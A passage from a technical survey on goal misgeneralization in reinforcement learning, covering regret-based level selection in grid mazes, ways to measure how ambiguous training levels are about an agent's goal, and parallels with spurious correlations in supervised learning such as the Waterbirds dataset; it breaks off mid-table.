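Max-latest needs no such knowledge, but it cannot detect failure on a level where the agent has always failed. If a mouse has never reached the cheese in some maze, its highest and current returns are both 0, so its estimated regret is also 0, the same as in an unsolvable maze. The estimate rises above 0 only if the mouse reaches the cheese at least once and later fails. In the cheese games, the mouse probably reaches the cheese by chance often enough, because an untrained mouse moves almost at random and a trained one still makes some random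 moves.

It is harder to find out what a level is worth in Keys and Chests, because an agent has to pick up keys, find several chests and open them within 128 steps to show it, and chests are rare in the altered levels. The figures below are invented and ignore discounting, but they show how max-latest can rank two mazes in the wrong order.

| Maze | Best possible return | Best return so far | Current return | True regret | Max-latest regret |
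|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

The agent could gain far more in the second maze, where it spends its time gathering keys, but max-latest would favour the first, which gives the agent little reason to stop hoarding keys.

### What the experiments found

In the two cheese games, the adversaries selected distinguishing levels more often than those levels occurred in the source distribution, for every combination of method and estimator. In Keys and Chests, they did so only with oracle-latest estimates.

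In most cases, the extra distinguishing levels were enough to correct the agent's goal. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods prevented goal misgeneralization at α = 1%, and some did so at lower values, while domain randomization needed about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, most regret-based methods did better after 200 million steps than domain randomization after 1.5 billion. If training time is proportional to the number of steps, that is about 80 minutes for the regret-based methods and five hours for domain randomization.

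ACCEL with oracle-latest estimates learned the intended goal in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. At that share, a training run of Cheese in the Corner samples only about 16 distinguishing levels from the source. Domain randomization samples about as many but gives them no extra training, whereas ACCEL can store them, replay them and fill its buffer with edited copies.

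The other combinations did less well as α fell. Prioritized level replay with max-latest estimates was the least robust overall, and each method had a value of α below which its agents went back to pursuing the proxy. Theorem 2 does not predict such a threshold because its adversary can choose any level, whereas the adversaries in these experiments could choose only levels that the source or the edits had already produced.

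In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with max-latest estimates did worse than domain randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to biased estimates and suggest that ACCEL's flexibility made the problem worse. That is plausible, since ACCEL creates new levels by editing those that score highest. If chest-rich mazes score highest, it will produce more of them, while domain randomization keeps presenting key-rich mazes at their original rate. A regret-based method with poor estimates can therefore give an agent less useful training data than random sampling would.

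### Edits that create distinguishing levels

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could copy a distinguishing level but could not make one from an ordinary level. At α = 0 the source supplied no distinguishing levels either, so no choice among the available levels could have helped. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried three other sets of edits, which the table describes for Cheese in the Corner.

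| Version of ACCEL | What the 12 edits do to the cheese | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (main experiments) | Never move it | Best of the three versions without unrestricted edits |
| Binomial | Each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of placing the cheese again, on a random square with probability α and otherwise in the corner | Between identity and constant |
| Constant | The last edit always places the cheese again, with the same probabilities | Worst of the three |
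| Unrestricted | The last edit always moves the cheese to a random square | Distinguishing levels fill the buffer even at α = 0 |

Unlike the identity version, the constant version can create distinguishing levels. But when α is 1%, it also puts the cheese back in the corner in about 99% of its copies, so it loses nearly every distinguishing level it tries to multiply. The binomial version leaves the cheese alone in about 35% of its copies, which may be why it did better. Preserving a rare level therefore seems to have been more useful than creating one at the same low rate.

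The unrestricted version worked at α = 0 with both estimators, so the source distribution does not have to contain any distinguishing levels. But the edits must be able to produce them, and the reward must be correct on the levels they produce. In Cheese in the Corner, this means a designer has to let edits move the cheese. That designer could just as easily put the cheese on random squares from the start, and domain randomization on such levels also teaches the right goal.

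Unrestricted edits would be more useful in a large environment where hundreds of features can change and the designer does not know which ones coincide with the goal. The adversary could look for changes that raise regret. The grid games do not test this, because each has one known proxy and an edit designed to break it.

### Better estimates of regret

To work outside small games, regret-based training needs regret estimates that do not require solving every level exactly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still describes misestimated regret as a fundamental challenge for environment design.

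Regret can be estimated with a second agent, as Dennis and colleagues did in PAIRED. A generator builds levels in which this agent, the antagonist, earns more than the agent in training, the protagonist, and the difference in their returns is the estimate of regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a separate policy of this kind for future work. But the difference is only meaningful if both agents face the same task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a generator that appeared to tell the two agents apart, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. An antagonist trained on the same levels could also learn the same proxy, and if both mice run to the corner, the estimated regret is zero.

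Another option is to train a new agent to solve each level. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a method called FARR does this and takes a lot of computation when training takes many steps. ACCEL generates more than a million mazes in a run of Cheese in the Corner, so training a new agent for each one is infeasible.

Most methods instead estimate regret from the agent's own experience, and these estimates can be poor. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) examined the two most common estimates, one of which is a close relative of max-latest. The test used 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from levels the agent always failed to levels it always solved. The relative of max-latest was slightly correlated with how often the agent succeeded, and the other estimate gave high scores to many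 levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is the agent's poor prediction of its own future reward. Max-latest avoids this source of error by using the average return the agent actually earned, but it still requires an estimate of the best possible return.

Rutherford and colleagues proposed choosing levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and choosing levels this way beat the regret-based methods in their tests. It has a weakness against goal misgeneralization, because a mouse that always runs to the corner has p = 0 in most distinguishing levels, so their learnability is 0 and the method would not select them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list learnability among the objectives that nobody had studied for goal misgeneralization.

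*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) tested a case closer to the problem of rare distinguishing levels. Some of its mazes had a locked door and a key. In most randomly generated mazes the agent could ignore both, but in a few the door blocked the only way to the goal. Prioritized level replay with either of the two common regret estimates did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key.

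Mead and colleagues propose estimating regret from the critic's predictions of future reward. If the critic predicts a high return at some point in an episode and the agent then earns little, the agent probably missed reward it could have earned, and the size of the shortfall is the estimate. Prioritized level replay did much better on the key mazes with this estimate, which might also detect proxy goals. The critic that Langosco and colleagues examined in CoinRun predicted the most reward just in front of the end wall, so an agent that arrived there and received nothing would produce a large shortfall.

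The agent's return on an unsolvable level can likewise fall short of the critic's prediction, so Mead and colleagues set the score to 0 for any level that the agent has never solved. This rule would also discard every maze in which a corner-seeking mouse has never found the cheese. An adversary that has only the agent's record cannot distinguish a level that nobody can solve from one that the agent fails because it has the wrong goal. In the grid games, only the oracle could do so.

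## Measuring how ambiguous a training distribution is about the goal

While the agent learns, regret-based training adds levels that distinguish between goals. A designer may also want to know before training how ambiguous a set of levels is about the goal, meaning how far pursuing different goals earns the same reward in those levels. Several candidate measures exist, some from research on inferring reward functions from behaviour.

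Two invented training sets make the measures easier to compare. In both, the mouse starts 20 steps from the corner, the discount factor is 0.99, and ordinary levels have the cheese in the corner.

- Near set: in 50% of levels, the cheese is on one of the two squares next to the corner, 19 steps from the start. The mouse's route to the corner passes through the other square, so a mouse that visits the corner first reaches the cheese after 21 steps.
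- Far set: in 5% of levels, the cheese is 20 steps from the start in the opposite direction. A mouse that visits the corner first reaches the cheese after 60 steps.

### The distinguishing share and the average regret

The distinguishing share is the fraction of levels in which a policy that is optimal for the proxy can lose reward under the intended goal. A designer computes it by checking each level, using one reward function for the intended goal and another for the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided most of this work by building two level generators and choosing the mixture themselves. By this measure, the near set, at 50%, is ten times as informative as the far set, at 5%.

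Unlike the share, average regret accounts for how much reward is at stake. To calculate this average, the designer runs a proxy-optimal policy in the training levels and averages its regret. The result depends on what that policy does after reaching the corner.

| | Near set | Far set |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing share | 50% | 5% |
| Average regret of a mouse that visits the corner, then goes to the cheese wherever it is | 0.008 | 0.014 |
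| Average regret of a mouse that visits the corner, then searches only the squares next to it | 0.008 | 0.041 |
| Average regret of a mouse that stays in the corner | 0.417 | 0.041 |

The first two mice lose more reward in the far set than in the near set, although the far set has a tenth as many altered levels. Average regret ranks the two sets in the same order as the share of altered levels only for the mouse that stays in the corner. The near set would probably correct that mouse quickly, but it barely penalizes the mouse that searches only next to the corner.

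The two measures are linked. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of the levels is C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Then, among policies that are optimal for the proxy, the highest average regret is between αC and α, while the lowest can be close to zero even when α is large.

Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that an agent within ε of the best average return can still pursue the proxy if α is no larger than ε. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With ε = 0.01, both invented sets have an α above ε, yet a mouse that visits the corner first is still within ε of the best average return on the near set, because its regret there is only 0.008.

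Average regret does not capture anything that affects learning without affecting reward. In Cheese on a Dish, extra dish grids made agents more likely to pursue the dish but did not change the regret of doing so. The measure also covers only the proxy the designer has in mind. A mouse that goes straight to the cheese when it is next to the corner, and to the corner otherwise, has zero regret in the near set. This policy is not optimal for the goal "go to the corner", so a designer who computes regret only for corner-seeking policies would not consider it.

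### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

A designer could instead ask how many reward functions remain possible after training. The idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches an agent act and infers the agent's reward function.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two reasons why behaviour may not reveal which reward function an agent is optimizing. Representational unidentifiability arises because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, never changes the best behaviour. For example, no experiment can distinguish rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions have the same best behaviour in the environments the learner has seen but different best behaviour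 elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to this second problem, because an agent may not encounter situations that distinguish two goals until after training.

Amin and Singh give each state its own reward and write all the rewards as a list, R. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy and P_a the table for always taking action a. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

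(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Each row of the inequality requires the agent's chosen action in one state to be worth at least as much as the action a. The reward functions that satisfy every row form a region in the space of all reward functions. Each new environment adds rows, which can shrink the region but never enlarge it. Amin and Singh measure what remains unknown by the volume of this region. A more general measure is the probability that a reward function drawn from some prior lies inside it.

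In one example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest route to a square called x. It might value only x, or it might also value a square y a little and pass through it when this adds no steps. The agent's behavior in a second layout, with different walls, shows that y is rewarding. In a third, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows how the two rewards compare.

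Amin and Singh tested their algorithm on 10 by 10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five squares were worth 1 and the rest nothing. It chose each new maze to guarantee the largest possible cut in the volume of possible reward functions. After 25 mazes, the largest error in the estimated reward of any square was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The lowest error from a single maze was above 5. Progress with random mazes stalled, and Amin and Singh suggest that typical mazes from those generators provided no further information. Similarly, training on more levels from the same generator can leave a proxy goal in place.

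The volume ranks the near and far sets in the opposite order to the average regret of a mouse that visits the corner first. Suppose the cheese is worth a and the first visit to the corner is worth b, each between 0 and 1. A mouse that goes straight to the cheese in an altered level must value the corner so little that the detour isn't worthwhile:

b/a ≤ (γ^(c−1) − γ^(f−1)) / γ^(k−1)

The mouse takes c steps to reach the cheese directly, f steps if it visits the corner first, and k steps to reach the corner. The limit on b/a is 0.02 in the near set and 0.33 in the far set. If every pair of values for a and b is equally likely beforehand, 1% of pairs remain possible in the near set, 17% in the far set, and all of them with ordinary levels alone.

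The numerator is the regret of a mouse that visits the corner first. A small detour reduces that mouse's reward only slightly, so training hardly discourages it. But an observer who sees a mouse decline a two-step detour can conclude that it cares almost nothing about the corner. The levels that reveal most about a mouse's goal can therefore have little effect on that goal during training.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare sources of data without choosing a prior. If f(R) is the data that a reward function R would produce, f is no more ambiguous than another source g when

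f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. To apply this to training sets, let f(R) be the optimal behaviour under R in the levels of a set. Adding levels can then only reduce ambiguity or leave it unchanged.

Some pairs of training sets can't be ranked by ambiguity. Only the near set distinguishes a mouse that gives the corner no value from one that values it a tenth as much as the cheese, and only the far set distinguishes corner values of a tenth and a half. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such data sources leaves less ambiguity than either alone, which is an argument for moving the goal both short and long distances.

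These results assume unlimited data, so one altered level in 100,000 counts as much as one in two. In the grid games, however, agents trained with 0.001% of levels altered behave very differently from those trained with 10% altered. Skalse and colleagues list finite data sets as a subject for future work. They also prove that an optimal agent's behavior barely constrains the rewards in states it never visits. The number of surviving reward functions therefore depends heavily on which ones the designer considers possible at the start.

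### Distances between reward functions

Another approach is to measure how different two reward functions are. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) wanted to judge a learned reward function without training an agent on it. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks A first and puts C above B. An agent trained on it still goes to A, so it passes a test in the original environment. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

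Their distance, EPIC, has two steps. The first removes potential shaping, a kind of bonus that never changes the best policy because, over a whole run, the bonuses add up to an amount that depends only on the starting state:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

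D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

To measure goal ambiguity, a designer could compare the cheese reward with the corner reward and use the training levels as coverage. Both rewards depend only on where the mouse arrives, so the first step just subtracts a constant. Suppose the coverage includes arrivals at the cheese and at the corner equally often, and both are rare. In a share 1 − α of levels these are the same event, so ρ is about 1 − α and

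D ≈ √(α/2)

The distance is 0.50 for the near set and 0.16 for the far set. Calculated this way, it adds no information beyond the distinguishing share, because it ignores how far the cheese moves. The distance would also be about 0.07 in both cheese games at α = 1%, although domain randomization failed at that share in Cheese in the Corner and succeeded in Cheese on a Dish.

Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits the regret of an agent that optimizes the wrong reward function:

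regret ≤ 16K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

K must be large enough that, for every transition, K times its coverage probability is at least the probability that either optimal policy makes it. Training levels that always have the cheese in the corner give zero coverage to the moves a mouse would make to reach cheese elsewhere, so no K satisfies the condition in deployment. In this case, a distance of 0 on the training levels is a warning that training does not distinguish the two goals. A designer could look for this ambiguity by checking for a small distance on the training levels and a large one on a broader set. The bound is also loose, since with a discount factor of 0.99 the factor 16/(1 − γ) alone is 1,600.

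EPIC's first step pairs states at random, including pairs that could never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC therefore evaluates a learned reward function outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret as they define it. Their alternative is a family of distances:

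s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R)), d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂))

The function c gives the same result for reward functions that differ only in ways that never affect the ranking of policies. Then n removes differences of scale, and m measures the remaining distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that these distances give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret.

Gleave and colleagues pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If an agent moves to a random state whatever it does, all policies earn the same reward and regret is always zero. STARC distances can give a lower bound because each one is defined for a particular environment. The STARC theory also excludes states that the agent can't reach. If the cheese is always in the corner, this excludes every state where the cheese is elsewhere, so the distance between the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching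 the corner is 0.

### Disagreement between equally good policies

If the training data is consistent with more than one goal, policies with the same training return may behave differently in new levels. A designer could train several agents, discard those with clearly lower training returns, and record how often the others head for different places in unfamiliar levels, which doesn't require reward labels for those levels.

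Changing only the random seed is the simplest way to get different agents. In the yellow-line maze, these agents disagreed about whether to follow colour or shape. But in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the proxy consistently across seeds, so comparing seeds would probably have shown little disagreement even though the training levels fitted two goals perfectly. Agents may agree only because they share the same inductive biases.

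Diversification methods deliberately make the solutions differ. The paper *CoinRun* describes one of them, Diversify and Disambiguate, by Lee, Yao and Finn, as a single model with several output heads. Training penalizes the heads when their predictions on unlabelled data carry information about each other. Another method, by Teney and colleagues, trains a collection of models and penalizes them for relying on the same features.

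*CoinRun* applies the idea to reinforcement learning with an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation):

1. An agent trains on standard levels, with the coin always at the right.
2. It explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and records the images from the first 50 steps of each. It receives no reward information there.
3. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate reward functions. One turns out to match reaching the right-hand end and the other getting the coin.
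4. A person looks at a typical high-reward image for each candidate and picks the correct one.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

The resulting agent got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 new levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent and 55.5% for the blind one. A "prudent" version, which skipped step 4 and maximized the average of the two candidates, got it in 65.4%, so the person's single choice added about six percentage points.

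ACE shows that CoinRun's standard levels are consistent with at least two goals, but not how many others they are consistent with. The paper reports no tests on other environments. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it produces its candidates. The agent failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the paper does not separate levels where it died from levels where it missed the coin.

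The method depends on exploring levels in which the two goals differ. If the coin had stayed at the end in all 50 exploration levels, ACE could not have distinguished the candidates. Diversification also needs a rule for which policies count as equally good. Once a few levels distinguish the goals, a policy that pursues the proxy earns slightly less reward than one that doesn't, and the designer must decide how large a gap to tolerate.

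### A posterior over goals

Langosco and colleagues define a posterior distribution over behavioural objectives, the goals that a policy appears to pursue. If τ is a path the agent took and η(R) is the prior probability of goal R,

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × η(R)

In their 20 by 20 grid, the possible goals were every accessible square and the goal object's current location, all with equal prior probability. They assumed that an agent takes the best step towards its goal except when it moves at random, and averaged over all possible rates of random moves. They report how likely each path was to come from some goal-directed agent, but not the posterior over individual goals.

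A designer could measure ambiguity by applying the formula to the paths of a mouse that seeks cheese in the training levels and seeing how far the posterior narrows. An ordinary level leaves the odds unchanged, because the same path leads to the cheese and to the corner. In an altered level of the near set, only the last of the 19 steps is wrong for a mouse that wants the corner, so under the same assumptions about randomness, the level multiplies the odds of "cheese" over "corner" by 57. In an altered level of the far set, all 20 steps lead away from the corner, and the factor is about 10¹².

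With either set, a few altered levels would make an observer almost certain of the goal. Networks evidently don't learn the goal as easily, since agents in Cheese in the Corner could encounter thousands of altered mazes during training and still go to the corner.

The posterior is better suited to inferring what a trained agent has learned, but the prior must include the goal in question. If the prior covers only goals of reaching a single square, it gives no probability to a goal like "go to the cheese if it is near the corner". Like their definition of goal misgeneralization, the calculation is intractable in large environments.

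### Measures that do not need a named proxy

The distinguishing share, the average regret and a reward distance between the intended goal and a rival all require the designer to name the proxy in advance. A designer who has already thought of "go to the corner" can move the cheese, so these measures help least with proxies the designer has not thought of, which pose the greatest risk.

Measuring the volume of reward functions that fit the training data does not require naming a proxy goal, because that volume includes goals nobody has thought of. Measuring disagreement between policies does not require naming one either, but someone has to supply unfamiliar levels and interpret the differences. Computing a posterior over goals requires only a prior broad enough to include the proxy. In all three cases, the difficulty shifts to choosing the possible goals or the new levels.

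A designer can also use reward distances without naming a proxy, by learning several reward functions with different methods and measuring the distances between them. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned reward functions by these distances and argue that larger groups are more likely to be correct. That inference is doubtful for goal misgeneralization, because if a proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal, the largest group may consist of reward functions that match the proxy.

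### Predicting how often agents misgeneralize

None of the works discussed here measures ambiguity in several environments and then tests whether the measure predicts how often agents pursue the wrong goal. The three grid games allow only a rough check after the fact. The distinguishing share fails this check because agents needed a share of about 10% in two games and 1% in the third.

Average regret is a somewhat better measure. In the table, it is the share of altered levels at which agents learned the intended goal, multiplied by the estimated return lost by pursuing the proxy in an altered level, as a fraction of the best return.

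| Game | Share needed | Loss per altered level | Average regret at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | nearly everything | about 0.01 |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | about 6% | about 0.006 |
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | nearly 90% | about 0.09 |

Measured by regret, Keys and Chests is close to Cheese on a Dish, although their shares differ by a factor of ten. Cheese in the Corner is far from both. The regret figure for Keys and Chests assumes a 60-step detour, and it would be much higher if the mouse ran out of time. The thresholds are accurate only to an order of magnitude, so three games can't establish a relationship.

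Regret also doesn't measure how easily a network learns each goal. Brown and Young's model includes this as a strength for each colour and shape, but they fitted the strengths to agents in one kind of maze. A direct test would be to compute average regret and feature strengths for a new game before training, use them to predict the share of altered levels the game needs, and then train agents at several shares to check.

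## The parallel in supervised learning: spurious correlations and minority groups

Researchers in supervised learning measured the effect of rare counterexamples on a network before anyone had demonstrated goal misgeneralization. In supervised learning, a network learns from examples paired with the correct answer, or label, such as photographs tagged with what they show. A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. If nearly all the waterbirds in a set of photographs have water behind them, a network can label most of them correctly from the background alone.

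The background then corresponds to the proxy goal. Training examples in which the spurious feature and the label disagree, such as a duck in a forest, form the minority group, and only these examples penalize a network for relying on the background. The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any group.

| Goal misgeneralization | Supervised learning |
|---|---|
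| Intended goal | Core feature (the bird) |
| Proxy goal | Spurious feature (the background) |
| Distinguishing levels | Minority group |
| Average return in training | Average accuracy |
| Return on distinguishing levels | Worst-group accuracy |

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that many later papers use, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto photographs of water (oceans and lakes) or forest from another. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds appear against forest.

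| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the four counts but assigns them to the wrong groups. The table follows the original description, in which the 56 images show waterbirds on land. Classifying by background alone gives the correct label for 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%. The remaining 5% correspond to the distinguishing share.

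Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained to recognize objects in a large photo collection, and trained it on Waterbirds until it labelled every training image correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so a 40% error rate among waterbirds on land lowers it by only about half a percentage point. The training return of a corner-seeking mouse hides the mouse's failure in the same way.

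They found the same gap in two larger datasets. In CelebA, the network has to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" usually go with contradiction.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
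|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (1.2%) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 (0.9%) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 (0.7%) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

CelebA's smallest group has about 25 times as many examples as Waterbirds' smallest group, yet worst-group accuracy is lower on CelebA. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the CelebA result shows that a thousand counterexamples do not guarantee that a network learns the right feature.

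### Changing the strength of the correlation

Kirichenko and colleagues rebuilt Waterbirds with different shares of mismatched backgrounds and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. They also tested the networks on birds against a plain grey background.

| Share of minority images in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
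| 5% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 0% | 38.4% | 94% |

The first 5% of minority images raised worst-group accuracy by 35 points, and the next 45% raised it by another 18. Most of the gain came early, as it did in CoinRun when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of levels.

The size of that early benefit is uncertain. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 46.4% without minority images and 64.9% with 5% of them, a gain of 18.5 points rather than 35. On the 5% version, Sagawa and colleagues measured 60.0% after ordinary training with standard settings, but only 6.7% when they stopped training early. Training choices such as regularization strength and duration can therefore matter as much as the share of counterexamples, and a threshold from one set-up may not hold in another.

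Even a 1% minority can make a large difference when the core feature is easy enough to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on pictures that showed a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. The bottom image always determined the label, while the digit predicted it in 95%, 99% or 100% of training pictures. When the digit was 100% predictive, the networks used only the digit and classified none of the worst group correctly. At 99% and 95%, they had learned the bottom half well.

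Rare counterexamples can also slow learning without preventing it. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) describes a small artificial problem in which a spurious feature gives the wrong answer in a fraction ν of cases. The models tended to get stuck at an accuracy of 1 − ν, the most the spurious feature alone can achieve, and they needed more training steps to get past it when ν was smaller. Similarly, longer training gradually corrected agents in Cheese on a Dish.

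### Predictive features and available ones

How many counterexamples a network needs also depends on how easily it can pick up the spurious feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in training, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Availability corresponds to proxy salience.

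Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was less predictive but more available. They made a feature more available by amplifying it. One way to amplify a feature is to repeat it in the input, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did when they marked the dish in six grids. Some reliance on the shortcut is justified when the two features are correlated, so Hermann and colleagues measured how far each network's reliance exceeded that of a statistically optimal classifier. Networks preferred the shortcut when the two features were equally predictive, and with enough amplification they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut.

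For a very wide network with one hidden layer, they derived an approximate rule. The network relies more on the shortcut when

a_s × μ_s > a_c × μ_c

where a is a feature's availability and μ grows with its predictivity. If the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, the shortcut wins once it is about 1.24 times as available. If the shortcut is right only 60% of the time, it has to be about five times as available. The rule gives the direction of the preference but not its size.

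Hermann and colleagues found no such bias in linear networks. This is compatible with the simple linear model of the dish, in which six dish grids attracted the mouse six times as strongly as the cheese. The two features in Hermann and colleagues' data sometimes disagreed, whereas the cheese and the dish coincided in every ordinary level, so the model's training data could not distinguish them.

They then varied how well the background predicted the label in Waterbirds, while the bird predicted it 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on test images where bird and background matched and fell steeply on those where they did not. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. When the background was equally predictive, the networks made fewer errors on mismatched images if the bird was larger, patches of the background were missing, or the background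 had no colour. The proportion of mismatched training images needed for a given accuracy therefore depends on how prominent the background is.

The two properties are hard to separate outside artificial data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation to the label. The same paper found a second shortcut in Waterbirds. About three quarters of the images show landbirds, so a network can do fairly well by favouring that label whatever the picture shows. The paper's availability measure could not detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

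### Why a large network can memorize the minority

Every network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to completion on Waterbirds correctly labelled the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but the ordinary network got only 60% of its worst group right in the test. Large networks have enough parameters to store individual examples, so a network can use the background to label most images and memorize the exceptions from details unique to each image.

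Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested whether larger networks rely more on spurious correlations. They gave each group equal total weight in training, which should have removed the majority's advantage. On CelebA, their smallest network mislabelled 25.6% of test examples from the worst group. As the networks grew, their training errors disappeared, but their test error on the worst group rose above 60% even as average accuracy improved.

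Their explanation is that training favours the solution that memorizes the fewest examples. Suppose a rule based on the bird misclassifies 10% of Waterbirds images because some birds are small or oddly posed. A network that relies on the bird has to memorize those images, while one that relies on the background has to memorize the minority images.

| Training set | Images | To memorize when using the bird | To memorize when using the background |
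|---|---|---|---|
| Full Waterbirds | 4,795 | about 480 | 240 |
| 56 images from each group | 224 | about 22 | 112 |

A model can fit the full set more easily by relying on the background, but it can fit the balanced set more easily by relying on the bird, even though both sets contain 56 waterbirds on land.

Sagawa and colleagues tested whether the share or the number of counterexamples matters by randomly discarding majority images until every group was as small as the smallest. On CelebA this left 3.4% of the data, including all 1,387 blond men. A large network trained on this subset mislabelled 15.1% of the worst group, compared with more than 60% for large networks trained on all the data with equal group weights. The number of blond men had not changed, so the improvement came from their larger share. Worst-group error also fell on Waterbirds, where 4.6% of the data remained.

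In simulations with 3,000 training examples, they also varied the majority's share. The larger the majority, the more extra parameters hurt the worst group, and when the groups were equal in size, large models did better than all the small ones. With a majority of 90%, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. Because the total stayed at 3,000, a larger majority also meant fewer minority examples, so these curves cannot separate the two effects. Extra parameters hurt the worst group only when the spurious feature was at least as clean a signal as the core feature.

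The minority's share of the data also matters in their theorem for a simplified linear model. If fewer than about one example in 2,000 belongs to the minority, and the spurious feature has little enough noise, a sufficiently large model mislabels at least two thirds of the group on which it does worst. The theorem requires at least 100 minority examples but sets no upper limit, so the result would still hold with ten times as much data in the same proportions.

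When minority examples make up a small share of the training data, a network has little reason to learn to recognize the bird. Even when training gives it a reason, having few examples limits how well it can learn. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to do well on every group, its accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest Waterbirds group and by 1.0 point for the largest. The smallest group has 56 pictures, too few to show all the ways a waterbird can look against a forest.

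*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still found this pattern. Networks often labelled minority examples perfectly in training but did very badly on minority examples in the test. They relied almost exclusively on spurious features when those features were simple, such as the brightness of the background or the opacity of a watermark. They tended to do better when the correlation was weaker and only one group went against it.

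### Two ways to fail on the minority

Instead of memorizing the minority, a network can fail to fit it even in training. Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group results on Waterbirds show both failures. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, while group-robust training, described below, minimizes the error of the worst group. A strong penalty on large weights, or early stopping, prevents a network from memorizing every example.

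| Training | Worst-group accuracy in training | Worst-group accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
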